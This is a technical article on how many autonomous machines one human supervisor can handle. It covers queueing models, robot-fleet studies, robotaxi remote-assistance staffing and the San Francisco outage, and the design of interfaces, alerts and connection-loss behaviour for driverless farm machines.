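A machine can stop while the supervisor is still fixing another. If the five machines stop at random, the chance that at least one of the other four will stop is 18% during a 3-minute fix and 70% during an 18-minute fix.

Engineers calculate the resulting delays with a finite-source queue, also called the machine-repair model. The source is finite because calls come from a fixed number of machines, and a stopped machine can't stop again until it is fixed. The simplest version has one supervisor, who deals with one machine at a time. In this version, running times and fix times both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. A machine that has been running for fifty minutes is then as likely to stop in the next minute as one that has just started.

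Let N be the number of machines and r the interaction time divided by the neglect time. The probability that all of them are working is

P₀ = 1 ÷ Σ [N! ÷ (N − k)!] × rᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, … N

where k is the number of machines stopped. The average number working is

W = (1 − P₀) ÷ r

The second formula comes from setting the rate at which the supervisor fixes machines equal to the rate at which they stop, because the two must match over a long shift. The supervisor is busy for a share 1 − P₀ of the time.

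For remote fixes, r is 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05. The terms of the sum are 1, 0.25, 0.05, 0.0075 and two very small ones, which add up to 1.308. P₀ is therefore 0.764, and W is 0.236 ÷ 0.05, or about 4.7 machines out of five. For fixes that need travel, r is 0.3, the sum is 7.184 and P₀ is 0.139. W is then 0.861 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.9 machines.

The table applies the same formulas to other fleets.

| Machines | Time per fix | Working on average | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the fix begins |
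|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 min | 4.7 | 24% | 0.7 min |
| 10 | 3 min | 9.2 | 46% | 2 min |
| 21 | 3 min | 17.4 | 87% | 10 min |
| 4 | 18 min | 2.5 | 76% | 17 min |
| 5 | 18 min | 2.9 | 86% | 27 min |
| 10 | 18 min | 3.3 | Over 99% | 102 min |

Some of the lost time is spent on the fixes themselves. Even if each of the five machines had its own supervisor, 18-minute fixes would leave only 3.8 working on average. Sharing one supervisor lowers that average by about one more machine because some machines must wait for help.

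The last row shows that one supervisor can keep at most 60 ÷ 18 = 3.3 machines working, however many the owner buys. The fifth machine adds about a third of a working machine and the sixth about a fifth. With remote fixes the limit is 20, but a fleet of 21 falls well short of it because each stopped machine waits three times as long as its fix takes.

Fan-out therefore works better as an upper limit than as a target. It is still a useful first check because it needs only two measurements and quickly rules out a plan for one person to drive between ten machines. The queueing model uses the same two measurements and shows the performance the owner would actually get.

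### Choosing which machine to visit

Both calculations use a fixed interaction time. When the supervisor has to travel, interaction time depends on where the last fix was, so the order of visits matters. Suppose one stopped machine is 4 minutes east of the supervisor, and two others are 5 and 6 minutes west along the same track. Ignoring repair times, a supervisor who visits the nearest machine first reaches the three machines after 4, 13 and 14 minutes, for a total wait of 31 minutes. A supervisor who goes west first reaches them after 5, 6 and 16 minutes, for a total of 27.

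In *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022) studied how a supervisor should choose which robot to help when the robots are small and drive between rows of crops. Fallen plants and dense weeds can block these robots, and a remote supervisor cannot clear them. Earlier methods usually assumed that the supervisor operated the robots remotely, so that helping one robot didn't make the next one harder to reach.

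They represent the team as a network of points for the supervisor, the robots and a control centre where the supervisor rests. Each stopped robot has a reward, which is the extra distance it can be expected to travel if the supervisor visits it. A working robot has no reward, since a visit would achieve nothing. Each link between points has a cost, the travel time. The value of a route is

Q = Σ e^(−λt) × reward − μ × Σ e^(−λt) × travel time

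Here t is when the supervisor reaches each point, λ sets how quickly later rewards and costs lose importance, and μ is the value placed on the supervisor's time. μ is low when labour is cheap compared with the robots' work, and the best route then includes every stopped robot. When μ is high, the best route may skip a robot that is far away and has nearly finished its row.

Rewards and travel times change as the robots move, and the only known exact method was to compare every possible route. The algorithm therefore treats the fleet's current state as fixed. This turns the task into the profitable tour problem, which standard optimisation software can solve. The supervisor starts on the recommended route, and the algorithm recalculates it as the situation changes.

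Ji and colleagues proved a limit on the error this introduces. The best value in the snapshot differs from the best value in the changing situation by at most

(α + β)(n + 1) ÷ (λe) + ε × Σ (1 − e^(−λkT)), summed over k = 0, 1, … n

where n is the number of robots, α and β are the fastest rates at which rewards and weighted travel costs can change, ε is the largest difference between a reward and a travel cost, T is the longest journey between two points, and e is about 2.718. The error is small when the robots move slowly and the field is compact, and the limit grows with the number of robots. The proof works for any route, so following the snapshot's best route can lose at most twice this amount compared with the true best.

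The guarantee holds but may be loose. If λ is close to zero, so that a rescue in an hour counts almost as much as one now, the first term becomes so large that the limit is barely informative. The guarantee also applies to the value Q, not to hours of work saved. A simulated farm provides more practical evidence. There, the method beat simpler ones on both the time to finish the task and the supervisor's working time, and it ran fast enough for live use with moderately sized fleets.

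### How many robots people have managed

Several studies put the number of robots one person can supervise at roughly 10. In Olsen and Wood's study, people assigned goals to simulated search robots, and the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about 8. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that gives a range of 8 to 12. But Olsen and Wood suspected that the plateau depended heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found no plateau in some tasks.

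In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. A pilot could take manual control of one drone while the rest continued autonomously. Pilots kept their situation awareness with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts.

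Six pilots are too few to establish that the change in strategy happens at ten drones, but the change matters for the calculations. In the fan-out and queue models, a pilot who answers every alert from 15 drones counts as coping. That pilot may still not notice that two drones are heading for the same wall until software raises an alert, and it may not raise one.

Supervising more robots generally increases a person's workload and reduces their situation awareness, according to research by Wong and Seet reviewed in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026). The review also describes a system that estimates from eye tracking and task behaviour whether someone's situation awareness is high or low. It was right 74% of the time in a simulated task with two robots, so it cannot yet reliably detect when a supervisor has lost track of the situation.

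The largest number comes from a field study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised about 100 robots (Adams, Hamell and Walker, *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?*, 2023). However, *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the person's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

A figure of a hundred robots per supervisor can be consistent with the other studies, because a supervisor can give one command to a whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that this divides the interaction time among the robots in the group. If a 3-minute command serves ten robots, each robot's share is 18 seconds, and with a neglect time of 60 minutes the fan-out rises from 21 to 201. This works for sending a group to search a street, but it doesn't help when ten machines have each stopped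 for a different reason.

Fleets also change size during a shift. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones that changed by two at a time, and eighteen saw flocks of 8 to 24 that changed by up to 16.

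After a small increase, people tended to report the same or less workload than when the flock had already been that size. After a small decrease, they tended to report the same or more, as if the effort of supervising the larger flock had carried over. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but it fell when the flock grew by eight and improved when the flock shrank by eight.

The results suggest adding machines one or two at a time and expecting a tired supervisor to need time to recover after one is parked. They don't show how many machines a person can supervise. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could usually detect a missing drone, leaving the person to assign tasks and solve new problems, which the experiment didn't measure.

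### Spreading out the calls

The fan-out formula assumes that robots need attention at regular intervals, and a designer can sometimes arrange this. Idiap's *Making skilled manufacturing workers more effective through the supervision of multiple robots* describes a system in which one worker corrects two sanding robots that have learned the task from the worker's demonstrations. A robot will probably need correcting where the demonstrations vary, and the software adjusts each robot's speed so that only one reaches such a place at a time. A preliminary study found that this reduced the scheduled sanding time. The method suits factory work, where the difficult parts come at known points, much better than it suits a field with fallen branches.

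Sharing one person among several robots saves labour even if nobody schedules the robots' requests for help, but the robots perform somewhat worse. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) had one person guide four robots at once as they pushed objects aside to reach a target. Each attempt was limited to 300 seconds, so 20 attempts could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time if run one after another, or up to 25 minutes if run in five batches of four. When the robots shared a person, they waited an average of 15 seconds for guidance, took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often.

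A second person can take over one type of request for help. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots that were learning manipulation tasks. A floor operator walked among the robots, signalled when one needed help and reset the objects by hand. A teleoperator at a remote-control station guided robots out of difficult situations. This arrangement reduced switching between tasks, and only the teleoperator needed the long training in remote control.

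Both people served all twelve robots, so this result does not mean six robots per person. Dividing the work by type does not always increase capacity either. In the earlier fleet, where one stop in five needs a visit, two people who each do everything have a combined fan-out of 22. If one person handles only the remote fixes and the other only the visits, the visitor reaches the limit at about 17 machines, while the person at the screen still has time to spare. Splitting the work this way does keep someone at the screen at all times, so a 3-minute problem never waits for an 18-minute trip to end.

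In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied robots that practise a task by alternately doing and undoing it. When a robot fails to reset the scene, its arm waits in its home position until a person steps in. The researchers estimate that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time. Simple division suggests that one person could look after 32 to 117 robots.

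The researchers themselves point out that average load does not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits, which is a reason not to do that division. Even with ten robots and independent alerts, more than a quarter of the alerts at the higher load would arrive while the operator was busy. A delay means a little lost practice time for these robots, but it can have much more serious consequences for a vehicle that has stopped on a road.

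### What driverless-taxi companies disclose

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely help their driverless vehicles. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, gave the clearest staffing figures. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles.

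That ratio is not a fan-out, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging at any moment and the 70 agents do not include the people who collect stranded cars. But the figures do give an upper limit on the help available per trip. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips in that time, so each trip gets at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time on average. The actual average is probably much lower, because agents also spend time waiting for requests.

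*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate a neglect time. Motional came closest to giving a trend, writing that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the total fell.

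In their letters, the companies also describe how they keep waits short. At Waymo, an agent returns to a common pool after each request, so any free agent with the right certificate can answer any car. Pooling also helps in the queue model. With the 18-minute fixes, two supervisors keep 5.7 machines working if each has five, and 6.1 if they share all ten. Zoox monitors in real time how busy its staff are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of taxis available.

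Breaks matter too, because the fan-out and queue calculations apply only while the supervisor is present. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. A lone supervisor on that schedule is absent for about an eighth of the shift, so someone else has to cover or the machines have to wait.

### Answering a car and driving it

Most of these companies insist that their remote staff only give advice. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate. A truck might send a request for help with an unusual road closure. The specialist suggests what to do, and the truck follows the suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck must still be able to reach a safe state, for example by pulling off the motorway.

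This difference determines how many vehicles one person can serve. A remote driver cannot look away from a moving car, so its neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one. Someone who answers questions is busy only while reading and replying. If a car asks once an hour and the reply takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 121. Waymo's agents don't monitor particular cars, and the company says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies.

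Delay also matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its centres abroad. If a picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and the command takes as long to return, a car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres before it responds, even if the driver reacts instantly. The same half second makes little difference to a stationary car waiting for advice on whether a road is closed. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on how much delay is too much for remote advice.

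The boundary between supervising and operating is not always sharp. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. While driving, they are operators and can handle only one car. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

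Advice can still cause harm. The senator's report describes an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies say that their vehicles reject dangerous suggestions, but this car did not, although it could have. An estimate of how many cars one person can serve should therefore allow time for careful answers, since a shorter interaction time raises the fan-out even when the answer is wrong.

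The way an operator helps a vehicle also affects how long vehicles wait. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways for a remote operator to get automated vehicles past roadworks. With every method, stopped vehicles went unattended for longer on average as the number of requests rose. The average time was shortest when the operator planned a path for the vehicle to follow and longest with "trajectory guidance". The gap between the methods changed with the number of requests, so a comparison made with one vehicle may not hold on a busy shift.

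### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across much of the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 taxis there and that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. The taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that some of the resulting delays added to congestion.

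The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped at first, but that requests overloaded the system as the power cut continued into the evening. Waymo suspended the service that evening. Emergency services had trouble reaching the company to get stalled cars moved. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority.

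An average ratio of cars to agents cannot predict how many agents a surge in requests will require, because it is calculated as if each car needed help independently. Suppose, with invented rates, that each of 1,000 cars requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. About 17 requests arrive per minute, which keeps eight or nine agents busy. If the requests are independent, a minute with more than 30 would be rare, and 70 agents would seem far too many. But if a power cut makes every car request help once within five minutes, 200 requests arrive per minute, enough to occupy 100 agents. With only 70, the backlog initially grows by 60 cars every minute.

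Stopped cars also cause other cars to stop. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately may help a blocked car before it helps the car in front. This resembles the traversing supervisor's problem, except that here the order in which cars receive help affects which of them can use it.

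Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. More agents would have helped, but a company would need a very large number on standby for an event that may happen once a year. Waymo's remedy is to reduce the number of requests for help instead. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet during a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals don't need to send requests. This is the group command that lets one person supervise 100 robots, and it works because every car has the same problem. But the instruction must still reach the cars while mobile networks are failing.

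The same risk exists with five machines, because a storm or the loss of satellite positioning could stop them all at once. If each remote fix takes exactly 3 minutes, the last machine waits 12 minutes. With 18-minute fixes it waits 72 minutes, compared with an average of 27 minutes in the queue model, and starts work again after 90 minutes. If a machine can't safely stand where it stopped for that long, the supervisor has too many machines, whatever the fan-out.

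## Running several farm machines from a distance

Estimates of how many machines one person can supervise start from the point when the machines are already working. On a farm, someone also has to take each machine to the field, set it up and move it afterwards. People do much of this work beside the machine, so "remote supervision" describes only the part of the job between setting the machine up and moving it.

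### A working day

Before a driverless tractor can cultivate a field, the farmer needs a map of the boundary and of anything inside it that the tractor must avoid, such as a pond, an electricity pole or a corner that stays wet until June. Walking or driving round the field with a satellite receiver gives an accurate map. Tracing an aerial photograph is quicker but less accurate, and an error of a metre matters beside a ditch. The farmer can then plan the route at a desk and reuse the map for years, provided somebody updates it when a fence moves.

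Farmers using John Deere's system drive the tractor to the field themselves, according to Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022). They enter the settings in the cab, which takes about 60 seconds, then climb out and start the job from a phone. The 60 seconds don't include driving to the field, hitching the cultivator or setting its depth.

The farmer also needs an implement that works with the system. *What we have learned after two years of John Deere autonomous tillage*, by the Deere dealer RDO Equipment, explains that Deere's system does not work with other makers' tillage tools. *John Deere 8R and 9R Go Fully Autonomous* (2025) lists Deere tools from 2017 onwards as compatible, and the tool must carry its own satellite receiver. A farmer with another maker's cultivator would have to buy a compatible one to use the system for tillage.

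Somebody has to check that the field is clear before a driverless machine starts. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Quint Pottinger of Kentucky does this. At about 5:30 a.m. he sends a text message that wakes the computer on his driverless tractor, and by 6 a.m. he has looked through its cameras and started it. Cameras on a tractor show the ground around it, but they are less useful for spotting a walker at the far end of a large field or a calf behind a hedge.

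A Deere manager told AgriNews (2025) that the farmer can follow the tractor's progress on a phone and adjust the tool or the speed while it works. TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, written by a Deere employee, describes three kinds of notification: obstacles, problems with the quality of the work, and problems with the machine's condition.

When an obstacle alert arrives, the farmer has to judge whether the machine can safely continue. In *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Mann, Edet and colleagues describe an orchard system in which the tractor stops and displays a warning. The supervisor looks at the video and either clears the tractor to continue or sends a worker to move the obstacle. Designers generally prefer a false alarm to a missed obstacle, so shadows and tall weeds will trigger many of these alerts. After twenty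 false alarms in a row, a supervisor may tap "continue" without looking properly and miss a real obstacle, such as a calf.

Later the tractor needs fuel, and a planter or sprayer also needs seed, fertiliser or chemicals. Somebody has to remove any stones wedged in the cultivator and check the finished work. A coverage map shows where the machine went, but a farmer has to dig up some seed to check that the planter put it at the right depth. Then somebody folds the implement and becomes an operator again to drive the tractor to the next field.

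The table divides the day between what a supervisor can usually do remotely and what needs someone there.

| Step | From a distance | With someone present |
|---|---|---|
| Map the field | Plan the route, correct an existing map | Record boundaries and hazards accurately |
| Bring the machine | Choose the field and the time | Drive or haul it there |
| Attach and set the implement | Fine-tune depth and speed later | Hitch it, set it, look at the first pass |
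| Check the area | Look around the machine by camera | Look at the rest of the field, the gates and any footpath |
| Start | Press the button | Nothing, if the checks are complete |
| Monitor | Watch position, sensors and video | Nothing, unless the connection is poor |
| Answer alerts | Judge whether an obstacle is real | Remove it |
| Refill | Watch levels and arrange a delivery | Load fuel, seed, fertiliser or chemicals |
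| Clear faults | Restart software, change a setting | Clear blockages, repair breakages, free a stuck machine |
| Inspect the work | Read the coverage map and sensor records | Check depth, seed placement and missed strips |
| Move on | Plan the next job | Fold the implement and drive to the next field |

Every field therefore needs at least one visit, however reliable the machine is, and small fields need many more visits for the same area. If the tractor cultivates 5 hectares an hour, it works for eight hours in the 40-hectare field but only one hour in a 5-hectare field. If a person needs 45 minutes to move it and set it up, that is 45 minutes in nearly nine hours for the large field, but 45 minutes in every hour and three quarters for small ones. One person could then keep only two such tractors going in 5-hectare fields, even if neither ever stopped by itself.

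### Where the supervisor is

Edet and Mann (2020) interviewed university researchers, entrepreneurs and machinery-industry leaders who design driverless farm machines. The designers described four places from which a person might supervise the machines: in the field, near the field, at the farm office, and off the farm. A supervisor in the field would typically be driving a second machine and monitoring the driverless one on a screen in the cab. The table gives illustrative times for a farm whose office is 15 minutes from the field.

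| Location | Time to reach a stopped machine | What the supervisor can see |
|---|---|---|
| In the field, driving another machine | 2 minutes | The machine itself, when facing it, and a screen in the cab |
| Beside the field | 5 minutes | Most of the field, unless a hill or a tall crop is in the way, and a screen for details |
| Farm office | 15 minutes | Only what the cameras and sensors send |
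| Off the farm | An hour or more, unless someone else goes | The same as at the office, with less idea of the local weather and ground |

The fastest response to a breakdown doesn't always lose the least machine time. Mann and colleagues point out that when the driverless machine breaks down, a supervisor driving another machine in the same field has to stop too. If a repair takes 15 minutes, both machines stand idle for 17 minutes, a loss of 34 machine-minutes. The loss is 20 machine-minutes with a supervisor beside the field and 30 with one at the office. But the supervisor in the field gets a second machine's work done the rest of the time, so the arrangement suits a driverless machine that rarely stops.

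The supervisor's location matters much less for problems they can solve on a screen. For example, deciding that an obstacle is a weed takes about as long from the office as from the next row.

Edet and Mann concluded that supervision close to the field was the most viable of the four arrangements. A farmer there can bring supplies, make repairs and answer alerts without also having to drive a machine. Mann and colleagues apply this conclusion to large grain farms and say it was reached by comparing the options in pairs. The conclusion is an informed judgement, and nobody has tested it by running the four arrangements against each other. They also doubted that many farmers would pay an outside firm to monitor and service their machines, because farmers like to be self-sufficient and much of their work is urgent.

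Supervising by phone makes the choice of location less fixed than the four categories suggest. The same farmer may be beside the field at nine, in the office at eleven and in town for a spare part at two. Over that time, the trip to a stopped machine grows from five minutes to an hour or more, but the alerts look the same. Whoever sets up this kind of supervision should decide in advance who goes to the field when the supervisor is far away, and check which locations the law allows.

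### What the screen has to show

An operator who leaves the cab loses information they used to get without effort, such as the sound of the engine, the vibration of the seat and the view of the implement in the mirror. *Design of a teleoperation user interface for shared control* (Lorenz, 2023) lists this change in the kind of information as one of the main design problems, along with overcomplicated interfaces and unfamiliarity from being out of the loop.

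Mann and colleagues list seven things a supervisor should be able to do through the interface: start the machine, stop it or change its plan, read its sensors, see its key parts live, find it on a map, receive notifications, and check what it is about to do. A designer could easily leave out the last one. A map shows that the tractor is near the road, but the supervisor also wants to know whether it will turn before it gets there.

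In a survey about driverless sprayers, at least 75% of the farmers who responded considered it very useful to see details such as the fuel level, engine temperature, spray pressure, wind speed, travel speed, current location and height of the boom (the long arm that carries the nozzles). No more than half wanted a continuous display of the satellite positioning status, but at least three quarters wanted a warning if the signal was lost. A designer could also use warnings for other equipment that either works or doesn't, and keep the permanent display for quantities that change gradually, such as the fuel level.

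Camera view also matters. In one of the experiments that Mann and colleagues review, 29 experienced sprayer operators watched ten clips filmed from different positions. They generally preferred the views of the boom and nozzles, the ground ahead, and the whole sprayer from above. In another, farmers and students looked for frisbees scattered on the soil in footage from forward-facing cameras. The frisbees were easiest to find when the camera was tilted 30 degrees below horizontal.

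Software can recover some of the information a supervisor loses by not hearing the machine. A neural network used sound recordings of a combine harvester to classify it as idling, threshing or threshing at 80% of capacity, with about 99% accuracy on the longer recordings. Recognising three normal states is much easier than recognising a bearing that is about to fail, which is what an experienced driver listens for.

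### Whether live video helps

Live video uses a lot of data, so it helps to know what it adds. *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Nunoo, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Manitoba, compared two versions of an interface for supervising a sprayer. Both showed the view ahead and graphical indicators of tank levels, flow rates, boom height and nozzles, and one added two screens with video of the left and right booms.

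Twenty people aged 18 to 35, none with farming experience, used both versions in random order for about ten minutes each. Each trial included eight faults, such as a clogged nozzle or a low tank. Participants had to click as soon as they noticed a fault and then identify it from a list. The video was a recording of a small sprayer on a university lawn, with faults that the researchers had staged.

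| Measure | With boom video | Without boom video |
|---|---|---|
| Faults identified correctly | 150 of 160 (94%) | 126 of 160 (79%) |
| Average response time | 3.0 seconds | 2.9 seconds (no significant difference) |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 80 | 64 |

Participants were much more accurate with boom video, getting one fault in sixteen wrong, compared with about one in five without it. Their responses were slightly slower on average with video, though the difference could easily be chance, so the measurements don't support the thesis's conclusion that responses were faster with video.

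Everyone preferred the version with video, but 75% would rather open it when needed than have it on all the time. A quarter felt the video made the machine's status harder to understand. Letting the supervisor open the video on demand, or opening it automatically with an alert, would suit most of them and use less data.

An earlier simulator study by Panfilov and Mann, described by Mann and colleagues, found video less useful in practice. Participants looked at it only about 30% of the time and did not usually detect faults that way, though it gave them a sense of security. The two results are compatible if people notice a fault on an indicator and then use the video to identify it.

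Nunoo's accuracy result is probably less certain than the statistical test suggests, because the test treats 320 answers from only 20 people as independent. A bigger problem in applying the result to farms is that the experiment had eight faults in ten minutes, or one every 75 seconds, which is enough to keep anyone alert. A supervisor whose sprayer runs for an hour between faults has a much duller job, and the experiment didn't measure whether that person would be looking at the screen at all.

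### Tones, phrases and sentences

Most supervisors will be doing something else when an alert arrives. Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, tested how a fleet should report problems to such a supervisor. Thirteen people from a university supervised five simulated robots moving through rows of crops while solving word-search puzzles on paper. Each run lasted about eight minutes and included 15 failures: five collisions with the crop, five obstacles with room to pass, and five problems that needed someone to go to the field.

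When a robot failed, it stopped. The participant said which robot to deal with, learned what was wrong, and gave a spoken command such as "reverse and retry" or "sending human". Each person tried four kinds of alert in random order:

- With tones, each robot had its own sound, such as a siren for the red one and a violin for the purple one. A coin noise played once, twice or three times to give the type of failure.
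- With short phrases, a voice announced, for example, "Error at red."
- With full sentences, the voice gave the same information in a more conversational form.
- With no sound, the participant had to look up at the screen.

| Average result | Phrases | Tones | Sentences | No sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy to diagnose and fix the errors" (out of 7) | 6.54 | 5.54 | 5.85 | 3.85 |
| "Successful at guiding robots" (out of 7) | 6.77 | 6.15 | 5.85 | 5.46 |
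| "Overwhelming to use" (out of 7; lower is better) | 1.85 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 4.62 |
| Preference (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 1.38 | 2.23 | 2.62 | 3.77 |
| Puzzle words found per minute | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

Participants rated short phrases higher than both tones and sentences on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. With tones, people had to learn a code. Sentences took a few seconds longer, and people often answered before the voice had finished, so the system missed the reply and they had to repeat it.

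Participants found the most words in the puzzle with phrases, but the differences between the four conditions could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.78). The experiment therefore supports the view that phrases are more pleasant, but it doesn't settle whether they help people get more done. Kamboj and colleagues suggest that the small sample and the faulty speech recognition may have hidden a real difference. The participants also dealt with a failure every 32 seconds, which made them much busier than a farmer with five reasonably reliable robots would be, so a farmer might not mind a full sentence once an hour.

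### Alerts that people notice

Spoken warnings are of little use next to a running tractor. Mann and colleagues describe an experiment comparing seven ways to warn the supervisor of a simulated sprayer, with light, sound and vibration used alone and in every combination. Participants played a game on a second screen and clicked a button when they noticed an alert. Light with vibration produced the fastest responses in every setting, but its advantage was statistically significant only with background tractor noise. Edet (2021), in *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*, recommended this combination for supervisors in or close to the field.

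Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025), in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, tested 25 people and compared warnings that paired light with vibration to warnings that paired light with sound. Light with vibration was again faster, but this time only in quiet conditions. With tractor noise, there was no significant difference. Vibration works only if the device touches the skin. A phone on the workshop bench can buzz unnoticed, so a watch or wristband would be safer.

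People in the seven-method experiment responded faster when they watched the sprayer continuously than when they also played the game. But most of them became bored, and the researchers saw them yawning and shifting in their seats after a short session. Continuous watching would also remove much of the benefit of leaving the cab, so remote supervision has to work for someone who is not looking at the machine.

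### Ranking the alerts

An interface that sends every message with the same buzz trains the farmer to ignore the buzz. Mann and colleagues' own sprayer interface labels each message green, yellow or red by severity. With several machines, it also helps to rank alerts by what will happen if nobody answers, because the part that has failed is often a poor guide to urgency. A flat battery in the middle of a field can wait, and the same battery on a level crossing can't. One workable order is this:

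| Priority | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone could get hurt | A person close to a moving machine, or a machine outside its boundary |
| 2 | The machine has stopped in an unsafe place | A tractor across a farm road |
| 3 | The machine is still working but doing the job badly | A blocked row on a planter |
| 4 | The machine has stopped in a safe state | A branch in the middle of the field |
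| 5 | The machine will need something later | Fuel for another 90 minutes |

For the first two situations, the app should repeat the alert and call a second person if nobody answers within a minute or two. The machine itself must respond to the first situation before any message arrives, because a supervisor in another building cannot brake in time.

Bad work ranks above a complete stop because a stopped tractor only loses time, while a planter with a blocked row carries on and leaves a strip without a crop. If the rows are 76 cm apart and the planter travels at 8 km/h, one blocked row leaves 0.6 hectares unplanted every hour, and the farmer may not discover it until the rest of the field comes up. Where possible, the software should stop the planter for a fault like this, which changes the problem from bad work (third priority) to a complete stop (fourth).

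Supervisors can set some alert thresholds themselves. John Deere's *Operation Center Mar2024 release notes* (2024) describe phone alerts that farmers can set for low fuel and poor "singulation", which is how reliably a planter places one seed at a time. The right fuel threshold depends on how far the farmer is from the tractor. If the tractor burns 40 litres an hour and the farmer needs 90 minutes to bring fuel, the alert has to come with at least 60 litres left, plus a reserve.

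### When the connection drops

When the signal from a farm machine is delayed, its remote supervisor sees out-of-date information. Mann and colleagues report that a University of Manitoba team measured this delay by putting a small computer and camera on a riding mower and sending video over 200, 400 and 600 metres, by mobile network and by direct radio. Delays were under 300 milliseconds in most cases, and the mobile network was faster than radio where its signal was strong. At one site with poor coverage, mobile video arrived up to 86 seconds late.

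A tractor at 8 km/h travels 0.7 metres during a picture delay of 300 milliseconds and 191 metres during a delay of 86 seconds. With the longer delay, the supervisor can see the tractor approaching a gate that it passed more than a minute ago. A frozen picture is even more misleading, because it looks like a field where nothing is happening. The screen should therefore show the age of the picture and of each sensor reading, and clearly mark them as old after a few seconds.

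If a farmer hears nothing from a tractor for an hour, either the work is going well or the tractor can't report that it isn't. A simple remedy is to have the tractor send a short message every 30 seconds and have the farmer's phone or a server raise an alert if three in a row fail to arrive. The alert can't depend on the tractor, because the tractor may be unable to send it.

The designer has to choose what the machine does when it loses its connection. Stopping a tractor at once gives the tightest control, but ten two-minute gaps in coverage a day would then stop it ten times, and someone might have to approve each restart. A tractor that carries on for up to five minutes would keep working through all those gaps, but it could also travel nearly 670 metres while nobody could stop it remotely. Carrying on is acceptable only if the tractor can detect obstacles, stay inside its boundary and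 stop, all without an outside connection.

Losing satellite positioning is more serious because the machine can no longer locate the boundary accurately. It should stop within seconds unless it has another reliable way to find its position.

A machine that loses its signal must do more than brake to reach a safe state. A sprayer should close its valves first, or it will overspray the spot where it stops. The machine then stops any moving parts of the implement, sets the parking brake, turns on a warning light, and stores its position and the reason for stopping so that it can report them when the signal returns. Standing still may be unsafe on a steep slope or a road, so the route planner should avoid these places where it can, and the machine should check its connection before entering one.

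Mann and colleagues expect a machine that needs help to stay stopped until the supervisor has resolved the problem and cleared it to resume. It should also stay stopped when a lost signal returns, because a passerby may be pulling a branch out of the cultivator. Anyone working on the machine needs a switch on it that blocks every remote start until they release it themselves, much as a worker inside a robot cell must be protected from someone restarting the robot at the gate.

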